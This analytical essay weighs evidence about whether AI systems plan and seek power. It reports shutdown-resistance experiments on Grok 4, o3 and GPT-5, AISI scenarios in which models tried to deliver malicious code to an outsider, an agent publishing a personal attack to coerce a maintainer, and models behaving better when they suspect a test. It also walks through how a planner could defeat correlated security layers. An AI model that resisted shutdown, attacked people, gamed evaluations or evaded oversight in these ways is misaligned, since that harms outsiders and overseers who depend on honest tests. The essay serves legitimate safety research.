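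Palisade then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 percent of runs in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when told to comply even if this interfered with its task, but in only 2 percent when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and could not tell which took priority. The researchers built a similar test and told Gemini 2.5 Pro to allow the shutdown. It complied immediately in 84 percent of runs. When they added that this instruction took priority over everything else and explained how to comply, it did so in all 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting. Thorstad notes that the models still did not resist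 when told that a more capable system would replace them.

The DeepMind researchers also gave the shutdown order after the models had finished the problems, and the models always complied. Ward and colleagues test for intention in a similar way, by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the behavior stops. Because the models stopped resisting once they had finished the problems, they had probably resisted in order to finish them. A system that valued its own survival should have resisted afterward too, especially when it faced replacement.

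Ambiguous instructions explain the behavior of o3 and GPT-5 better than that of Grok 4, which the DeepMind researchers did not test. Grok 4 resisted shutdown in two-thirds of runs after being told to accept it even at the expense of its task, an instruction that is hard to call ambiguous.

The DeepMind result also doesn't show that the models weren't planning. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its math problems has chosen a means to an end, and staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. The clearer instructions may have outweighed this reasoning without removing it. If so, a model that obeys them might still take other unwanted steps that the instructions don't forbid.

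Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations. He argues that this is weak evidence of how models would act in more dangerous situations, because the experiment used a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and because one model accounts for most of the resistance that remained when the instructions were clearer.

### Anecdotes, controls and mental vocabulary

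In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticize this kind of research more broadly. They work at AISI, which later investigated Mythos 5. They compare research on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird", which her trainers took as a new phrase. Such stories convinced many researchers until Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. He also considered the possibility, which nobody had ruled out, that the apes had simply learned to keep making signs until they got food or a tickle.

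Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming:

- **Anecdotes.** A widely repeated story has GPT-4 hiring a human worker online and lying to him to get past a test meant to block bots. A researcher had suggested the hiring site and did the browsing.
- **Missing controls.** In one study, models gave wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics after the researchers had told them to. This may show only that models follow instructions.
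- **Unclear theory.** Many studies give a model two conflicting goals and count one of the possible responses as scheming. A model that wavered between recommending two desserts might be doing the same thing, and nobody would worry about it.
- **Mental vocabulary.** Some papers describe models as "pretending" or "willing" to do harm. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly does not thereby show any desire to rob people.

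The dessert comparison applies directly to the shutdown dispute, where the DeepMind researchers supplied the missing controls. It also suggests interrupting the math problems with a harmless conflicting order, such as an instruction to switch to geography, and measuring how often models ignore it. Neither group seems to have run this test. If models ignored that order about as often as they resisted shutdown, the resistance would have little to do with shutdown in particular.

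Summerfield and colleagues also expect the objection that a single example is enough when the worst case would be catastrophic. They reply with the analogy of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. One bad call doesn't tell us whether the player cheats or made a mistake, so we need to know how often it happens and in whose favor. Another objection is that models sometimes write out their schemes, but they reply that such text may reflect only part of what determines a model's behavior. They concede that the comparison with apes is imperfect because AI, unlike apes, becomes more capable every few months, so careful studies of it may arrive too late to be useful.

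Later events weaken the complaint that the scenarios are contrived. Nobody at AISI designed the July test to tempt a model into attacking an outsider. Anthropic (2026) cites another real case, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer after he rejected its code. Anthropic describes this as an attempt to coerce him into changing his decision. The agent did publish the attack, but Anthropic infers the agent's purpose from one event, which Summerfield and colleagues warn against.

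The AISI replays meet most of their standards. The researchers counted outcomes, varied how many clarifications the model received and compared several models. "Motivated reasoning" is still a mental term, but we can restate it as the behavioral claim that the model's errors favor whichever conclusion lets it continue. That claim could have turned out false, and it resembles the question about the tennis player's calls. A good further test would reverse the incentive, so that the model could finish its task only if the maintainer were real, and check whether its errors then favored that conclusion.

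### Telling inability from lack of effort

An agent that doesn't do something may be unable to do it, or it may not be trying. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) separates the two by testing a model's abilities and then measuring how fully the model uses them in a larger task that requires them. Performance on the larger task alone would mostly measure ability. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives the related example of a mouse that wants cheese it can't reach, which may be indistinguishable from a mouse that is just wandering about.

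Suppose an agent can reliably compare 20 train fares when asked to do only that. When asked to book the cheapest train, it checks three fares and buys a ticket. It would find the cheapest train 95 percent of the time if it used its abilities fully and 5 percent of the time if it chose at random, but it actually finds it 50 percent of the time. It has achieved (50 − 5) / (95 − 5), or half, of the improvement over chance that its abilities allow. An agent that could compare only a few fares might book the cheapest train just as often while using its abilities fully.

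Everitt and colleagues found that most models were not fully goal-directed on their four tasks. This matters for the behavioral criterion because an observer who assumes that a model will do everything it can to reach its goal will often overestimate what it does. An agent that falls short may also have been pursuing another goal, such as answering quickly, or may not have recognized that its skill applied.

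The distinction is even more important for harmful behavior. In their 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what reason its written reasoning mainly gave when it did not:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
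| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same attack rate, but a more capable version of GPT-5.5 might have attacked more often. The researchers suggest this may partly explain why attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The models' stated reasons are only indicative, because many runs contained a mixture of reasons and written reasoning can be incomplete. The researchers could check them by removing the obstacles and seeing which models then attacked.

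### Models that suspect a test

Opus 5.5 may have behaved well because it respects the limits of a task or because it suspected it was being tested. A test that the model recognizes as a test can't distinguish between these explanations, just as ordinary CoinRun levels couldn't distinguish an agent that sought the coin from one that ran to the end of the level.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly change its measured rate of attacks. Suppose a model attacks in 60 percent of the runs it believes are ordinary work and in none of those it suspects are tests of its conduct. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of runs, its measured attack rate will be 6 percent. A model that attacks in 6 percent of all runs, whatever it suspects, would get the same score but be far safer in real use.

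A model may behave better than usual if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, but worse if it suspects only that the people and systems around it are simulated, because it then expects no one to get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore measured both suspicions. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32 percent may be higher than it would be on the real internet.

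Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of its reasoning texts, but when the researchers asked it about the purpose afterward, it identified a test in 45 percent of cases. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less than older ones but suspected a test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the models' values had improved or only their ability to recognize tests.

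They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated, and OpenAI found signs in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic that models thought they were in a simulation. A model that considers harm acceptable in simulations is dangerous if it sometimes mistakes the real world for one.

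### What internal evidence added

The AISI investigation relied on the model's actions, answers and written reasoning. The DeepMind team specializes in the internal workings of networks, but for its reply on shutdown it changed the instructions and read the models' written reasoning. Neither inquiry identified an internal state representing the model's goal and then altered it to see whether the behavior changed.

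In its own assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity at the time indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. This makes an innocent mistake a less likely explanation for such actions in general. But the finding doesn't come from the July incident, and internal activity that represents "this is against the rules" doesn't necessarily influence what the model does next.

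Anthropic had also rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its behavioral tests, but in AISI's scenarios Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often. Length limits may explain part of the difference, because they cut short 153 of the 200 runs with Opus 4.8. Still, two models with similar results in one set of tests can behave very differently in another.

Researchers have also looked for test awareness that a model doesn't write down. In an audit of the later Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading internal activity examined each transcript, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate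 of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

Researchers could get such an estimate by suppressing the activations that represent being in a test, rerunning the same scenarios and comparing the attack rates. If Opus 5.5 still refused to attack, its good record would be much stronger evidence about its conduct outside tests. As a control, researchers would also need to suppress unrelated activations of similar strength, because any disturbance might make the model worse at following its instructions.

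## Which criterion the argument for catastrophic risk needs

An agent with a good record in tests might still act differently if it had a real opportunity to gain power. Carlsmith's argument is about such opportunities. It has six premises, all concerning the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and *strategic awareness*, meaning that their world models represent fairly accurately what gaining power over people would lead to.
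2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy these systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that sometimes would but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems meet situations in which they do seek power this way, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
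6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021, Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5 percent. By May 2022, he had raised it to more than 10 percent.

Planning appears in the first premise, but it matters most as a reason to believe the third and fourth. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns. Because of a flaw in its objectives, it supplies only town A during certain storms. This could seriously harm town B, but it doesn't threaten humanity. The system would be far more dangerous if it also broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or stopped engineers from taking it offline. We might expect it to do so because a planner with a good enough world model could work out that both steps would help it supply town A. The claim that flawed objectives tend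 to lead to power-seeking in this way is called *instrumental convergence*.

Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. Training might produce a grid system that plans how to supply town A but never considers seeking power. He doubts this would be easy, because the system would have to keep overlooking useful options it could recognize.

Nobody has seen an AI system with a real chance of taking control from humanity, so the argument depends on a prediction about new situations. Carlsmith says we should expect a system in such a situation to seek power by default if it is planning toward a problematic objective, power would help it achieve that objective, and its world model lets it recognize this. The choice between the two criteria depends on which of them could justify that prediction.

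### Close enough to planning

Carlsmith's standard example of planning is a person organizing a trip from New York to San Francisco. The person uses a model of what different actions would lead to and chooses actions whose outcomes rate highly. Carlsmith doesn't need to settle whether human minds really work this way, which is disputed. He counts a system as a planner if what it does is close enough to this process to justify similar predictions. The system doesn't have to represent its objective explicitly, maximize expected utility or plan all the time.

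| System | Does it plan, according to Carlsmith? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Yes | It learns a model of a game and uses it to plan moves |
| Thermostats, forest fires, robots that twitch at random | No | They do nothing close to using a model to pursue outcomes |
| AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft | Unclear | It carries out long, flexible strategies, but perhaps not because of their long-term consequences |
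| A text predictor like GPT-3 | Unclear | It might plan as it writes, but its outputs need not reveal this |

Carlsmith's standard is best understood as a claim about what a system would do across a wide range of situations, including ones that nobody has observed. It resembles a behavioral criterion because it allows any mechanism that makes no difference to the predictions. But Carlsmith regarded whether AlphaStar met the standard as an open question, even though anyone could study its behavior, and he accepted MuZero because of how it works. Past behavior and internal mechanisms can both be evidence that a system meets the standard, but neither criterion is equivalent to it. For example, a database of turns with entries for every road closure would meet the standard for routes without searching.

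This flexibility can make the argument circular. Carlsmith says he tried to define his terms so that the predictions would hold. But if a system counts as a planner only when the predictions hold, we can't justify them by first calling it a planner. He also warns that people may use a weak sense of planning at one point in an argument and a strong sense at another. For example, somebody might call an AI travel agent a planner because it books sensible trains, then conclude that it would resist being switched off before it had finished booking. Booking sensible trains shows only that the agent plans in the weak sense, which isn't enough to support that conclusion.

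### Why the predictions should hold in new conditions

Shah pointed to this same gap in his 2021 objection to jbkjr. He accepted the intentional stance as an explanation of what people mean by agency, but not as a foundation for arguments about AI risk. Such an argument has to explain why the stance would keep working when it predicts human extinction, which we have never observed. Shah suggested three kinds of evidence that might help: details of the mechanism, extrapolation from trends, and analysis of what kinds of system training tends to produce. Only the first requires looking inside the system, so his objection does not by itself favor the mechanistic criterion.

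jbkjr replied that such evidence would add to the intentional stance without replacing it. People worry that AI systems will fail in ways that look goal-directed to us, so the intentional stance tells us what needs explaining. The remaining task is to find out what it is about these systems that would make a description of their goals hold up in new conditions. Shah agreed.

The best reply for a behavioral approach is that past behavior can supply some of the missing evidence if it is varied enough. Carlsmith outlines a version of his argument that doesn't mention agency. If a system has promoted some outcome in many complex situations, and we have reason to expect it to do so in a new one where power would promote that outcome, then we should expect it to seek power there. Similarly, a travel agent that has gotten people to their destinations despite strikes, storms and canceled bookings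 will probably find a way around the next obstacle too.

The agent's behavior is harder to predict when the obstacle is a person trying to switch it off. Carlsmith notes that the case for expecting power-seeking is weaker if training also rewarded the system for achieving the outcome without visibly seeking power. The system's past behavior then includes both getting results and staying within limits, and may not show which would continue if the two conflicted. The bounds that Bellot and colleagues derived support this, since past behavior can be consistent with several predictions even when the system's utility is known.

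Shah had earlier stated the risk without assuming any internal search, in a comment on the post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019). The post criticized Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer for excluding humans, whose optimization is mostly implicit, and a simple network that learns to go to the nearest key and keeps doing so when its designers no longer want keys. Shah described the risk as the possibility that a system's capabilities carry over to new situations while its objective, as defined by the intentional stance, does not. He warned that developers who thought only of search might look for an objective in a network's weights and miss dangerous systems that don't store one there.

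This is consistent with what Shah wrote in 2021. That comment describes how things could go wrong, while the later one raises the question of why we should expect them to go wrong in an extreme situation. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization in much the same terms as the 2021 comment. Experiments such as CoinRun show that it happens, but an agent that runs past a coin gives us little reason to expect that a different system would try to escape human control.

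### Definitions based on cognition

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called his definition "very mechanistic" and contrasted it with Dennett's approach. Carlsmith considers Richard Ngo's 2020 analysis of AI risk the most similar to his own. Like Hubinger, Ngo wanted a definition based on cognition, but he found the idea of an explicitly represented objective hard to apply, since it is unclear what a human brain represents explicitly. He also objected that Hubinger's definition does not distinguish planners such as humans from procedures that only make small local improvements.

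Ngo's objection to Dennett was that we can predict a system from its goals only if we already have some idea of what they are. We have that knowledge for people and familiar machines, but perhaps not for a new network with a trillion parameters. Ngo proposed six traits instead, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

| Trait | A system with the trait | A system without it |
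|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | Models the world but leaves itself out |
| Planning | Considers many sequences of actions, including long ones | Considers only a narrow range of plans |
| Consequentialism | Chooses plans by the value of their outcomes | Follows rules whatever the outcome |
| Scale | Takes distant and long-term effects into account | Considers only local or immediate effects |
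| Coherence | Works as a whole toward the plan it judges best | Has parts that work against each other |
| Flexibility | Changes its plan when circumstances change | Keeps following its original plan |

The list helps explain why search alone is not enough for catastrophic risk. Ngo thought that a GPS navigator was consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers around traffic, and that it might have slight traces of some other traits. A navigator that searches meets the mechanistic criterion more clearly than almost any neural network in this debate. But it lacks what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. Its map contains only roads, so its search can't reveal that stopping an engineer from switching it off would help it finish a route.

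These traits describe cognition, but we can test several of them through behavior. For example, we can test whether a travel agent is flexible by canceling a train. A system could gain power without having every trait to a high degree. Ngo himself pointed out that humans came to dominate the planet without anyone planning over centuries, because many individuals each expanded their influence a little.

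In a later paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) still refer to the system's internals, warning that advanced AI could learn internally represented goals that generalize beyond the conditions of its training. Both properties matter, because an internal goal that influenced a system only in familiar conditions would not support a prediction about new ones.

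### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard are skeptical of both approaches. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they ask what it would mean for a mouse to have the goal of eating cheese. It might want this particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Further experiments could distinguish some of these goals, but we could always describe the remaining ones more finely.

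Looking inside the mouse might not settle the matter either. Two mice could pursue cheese through quite different mechanisms, and even one mouse could have several. A mouse's goal might also depend partly on its surroundings. For example, a mouse that searches for something yellow, without representing cheese at all, could reliably find cheese because cheese is the yellow thing in its maze. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

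The argument about power can hold despite much of this ambiguity. A travel agent's goal might be to get a colleague to Lyon, to get her to a meeting there, or to have its user mark the task as complete. Switching the agent off before it books anything would interfere with all three. Instrumental convergence predicts the same behavior for a wide range of goals, so an observer doesn't have to know which one the agent has. The differences would matter for other predictions, such as what the agent does if the meeting moves to Paris.

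Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that these measures may be useful in practice if researchers apply them in suitable settings and state their assumptions. That is enough for a risk assessment, which needs a reliable prediction more than a final account of what goals are. They propose instead observing AI agents in realistic simulations without attributing goals to them. But they concede that people may use these agents differently in the future, which would make today's simulations less relevant. Anyone relying on simulations would therefore face Shah's problem again and have to explain why the observed behavior would continue in the real world.

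### Planning that drives behavior

In a later essay on when to worry about AI power-seeking, Carlsmith separates the ability to plan from acting on a plan. He lists four conditions on a system's agency:

- **Planning capability:** The system can search over plans, choose among them and carry them out.
- **Planning-driven behavior:** A planning process drives what the system does in the case at hand.
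- **Execution coherence:** The system keeps to its plan for long enough to carry it out, unlike somebody who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops.
- **Consideration of power-seeking:** The plans it considers include some that involve gaining power in unintended ways.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of this analysis, already included the second condition. It notes that a language model may be able to produce effective plans, as in the business-plan example, without using a planning process to choose its words. People can also plan but often act without planning. The chess network is a related case, because its look-ahead can favor a winning move that later layers override.

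This condition is closer to the mechanistic criterion than the 2021 standard was, since it concerns what causes a particular action. Meeting it therefore takes more than a general verdict that a system "plans". An AI travel agent might plan its bookings carefully but reply to a shutdown request out of habit. To predict whether it would resist, we need to know whether planning would drive its response to that request.

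Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet the first three conditions, at least weakly. He finds it harder to judge whether they consider gaining power and whether their objectives extend far enough into the future. An agent that has to finish a coding task within ten minutes, for example, may not have time to break into other computers and benefit from the extra computing power.

Even a planner that meets all these conditions may decide not to seek power. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company and go on the run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values the money at 100 and her ordinary life at 20. Her reluctance to lie and steal counts for −30, and getting caught would be worth −80. If *p* is her chance of success, the theft is worth:

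*p* × (100 − 30) + (1 − *p*) × (−80) = 150*p* − 80

At even odds this comes to −5, so she keeps working. She steals the money only if her chance of success is above two-thirds. If her reluctance counted for 80 or more, she wouldn't steal even if she were certain to succeed.

A colleague who is honest out of habit would behave exactly like her unless the company's security became weak enough. Tests under good security therefore can't distinguish them, although knowing how each decides would help us predict what they would do later. Planning matters to the argument about catastrophic risk for the same reason. A planner's behavior can change when its opportunities change, even if its goals stay the same.

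### A system that acts like a planner without planning

*Malign generalization without internal search* (2020) describes a system that competently does the wrong thing without searching. An AI system learns to land a spacecraft on pads that are always red during training. It follows simple rules, such as firing one thruster harder if there is red ground to the left. If it is above a red crater and a blue landing pad, it will steer skillfully into the crater.

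The post suggests that a system with this structure could become very capable if its rules called on complicated subroutines, some of which might search. Hubinger replied in the comments that he would call such a system an optimizer whose objective depends on the situation. He thought that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would probably require optimization, though he was uncertain. If he is right, this mixed case is rare among the most dangerous systems, and competence across a wide range of situations is itself evidence of planning. But shortcuts like the taxi network's compass can also work in many new situations.

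If a system would act like a planner in every situation that matters, it meets Carlsmith's standard, and all six premises can apply to it. The harder case is a system that acts like a planner in tests but would stop doing so elsewhere. The premises then fare differently:

- **The first two** lose some support. The system is not an example of the kind of planner in the first premise. If it did valuable work anyway, developers would also have less reason to build real planners, which Carlsmith says would be a considerable comfort.
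- **The third and fourth** lose their main support, because we can't infer that the system will seek power just because power would be useful. It could still have learned a habit of acquiring resources, or people could give it too much control.
- **The fifth** becomes less likely. Pathogens and computer viruses show that something can spread and be hard to remove without planning, but a system that can't work out new responses should be easier to contain.
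- **The sixth** doesn't depend on the mechanism, since it concerns only whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

Mistaking such a system for a planner would be a false positive. Its developers might restrict it unnecessarily and lose useful work, including safety work. Carlsmith expects that systems without the dangerous kind of planning could check code for hidden backdoors or judge whether another AI system's proposed action is suspicious. The developers might also choose the wrong remedy. For example, they could search the landing system for a hidden plan to reach the crater when they only needed to train it with pads of different colors.

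### A system that plans without acting like a planner

This can happen in two quite different ways. In one, the system forms plans that don't influence what it does. The first two premises may still hold, because the system could have the relevant abilities and be worth deploying. The third and fourth lose support because the plans don't produce power-seeking, and this leaves the fifth without support. It would be correct to treat the system as harmless for now, but that could change if further training or new software connected its plans to its actions.

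In the other case, planning does drive the system's behavior, but too rarely for observers to notice, or only when an opportunity arises. A commenter on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* illustrates this with three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol reads and socializes, and would leave only if she happened to find an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day but spends the remaining hour studying the guards and working out how to escape.

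Bob behaves like Carol for 96 percent of his day. But suppose the prison has five layers of security, each of which works 90 percent of the time. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, which is an acceptable risk if the prisoner is Carol. Bob, however, can look for a moment or a method that defeats all the layers at once. If their failures were perfectly linked, the chance would be one in ten, or 10,000 times higher. Bob is therefore almost as dangerous as Alice, even though he would score low on a measure of how much of his behavior is goal-directed.

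All six premises can still be true in this case. The third may even become more plausible, because it concerns systems that look attractive to deploy although they would seek power in some situations, and a planner that doesn't look like one fits that description well. Overlooking such a planner would be a false negative, which could do much more harm than a false positive because the system might act on its first good opportunity and leave no chance to correct the mistake. *Giving AIs safe motivations* identifies "generalization without room for mistakes" as the most fundamental problem in shaping what AI systems are motivated to do.

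We can decide how much evidence to require by comparing the harm from missing a dangerous planner with the harm from taking unnecessary precautions. Suppose the first is 99 times as large as the second, and the precautions would work. Precautions are then worth taking whenever the probability that the system is a dangerous planner is above 1 percent. A much larger ratio would justify precautions for almost any capable system, so developers would need good evidence before relaxing them. A clean test record would not be good evidence if a dangerous planner would have behaved just as well in the same tests.
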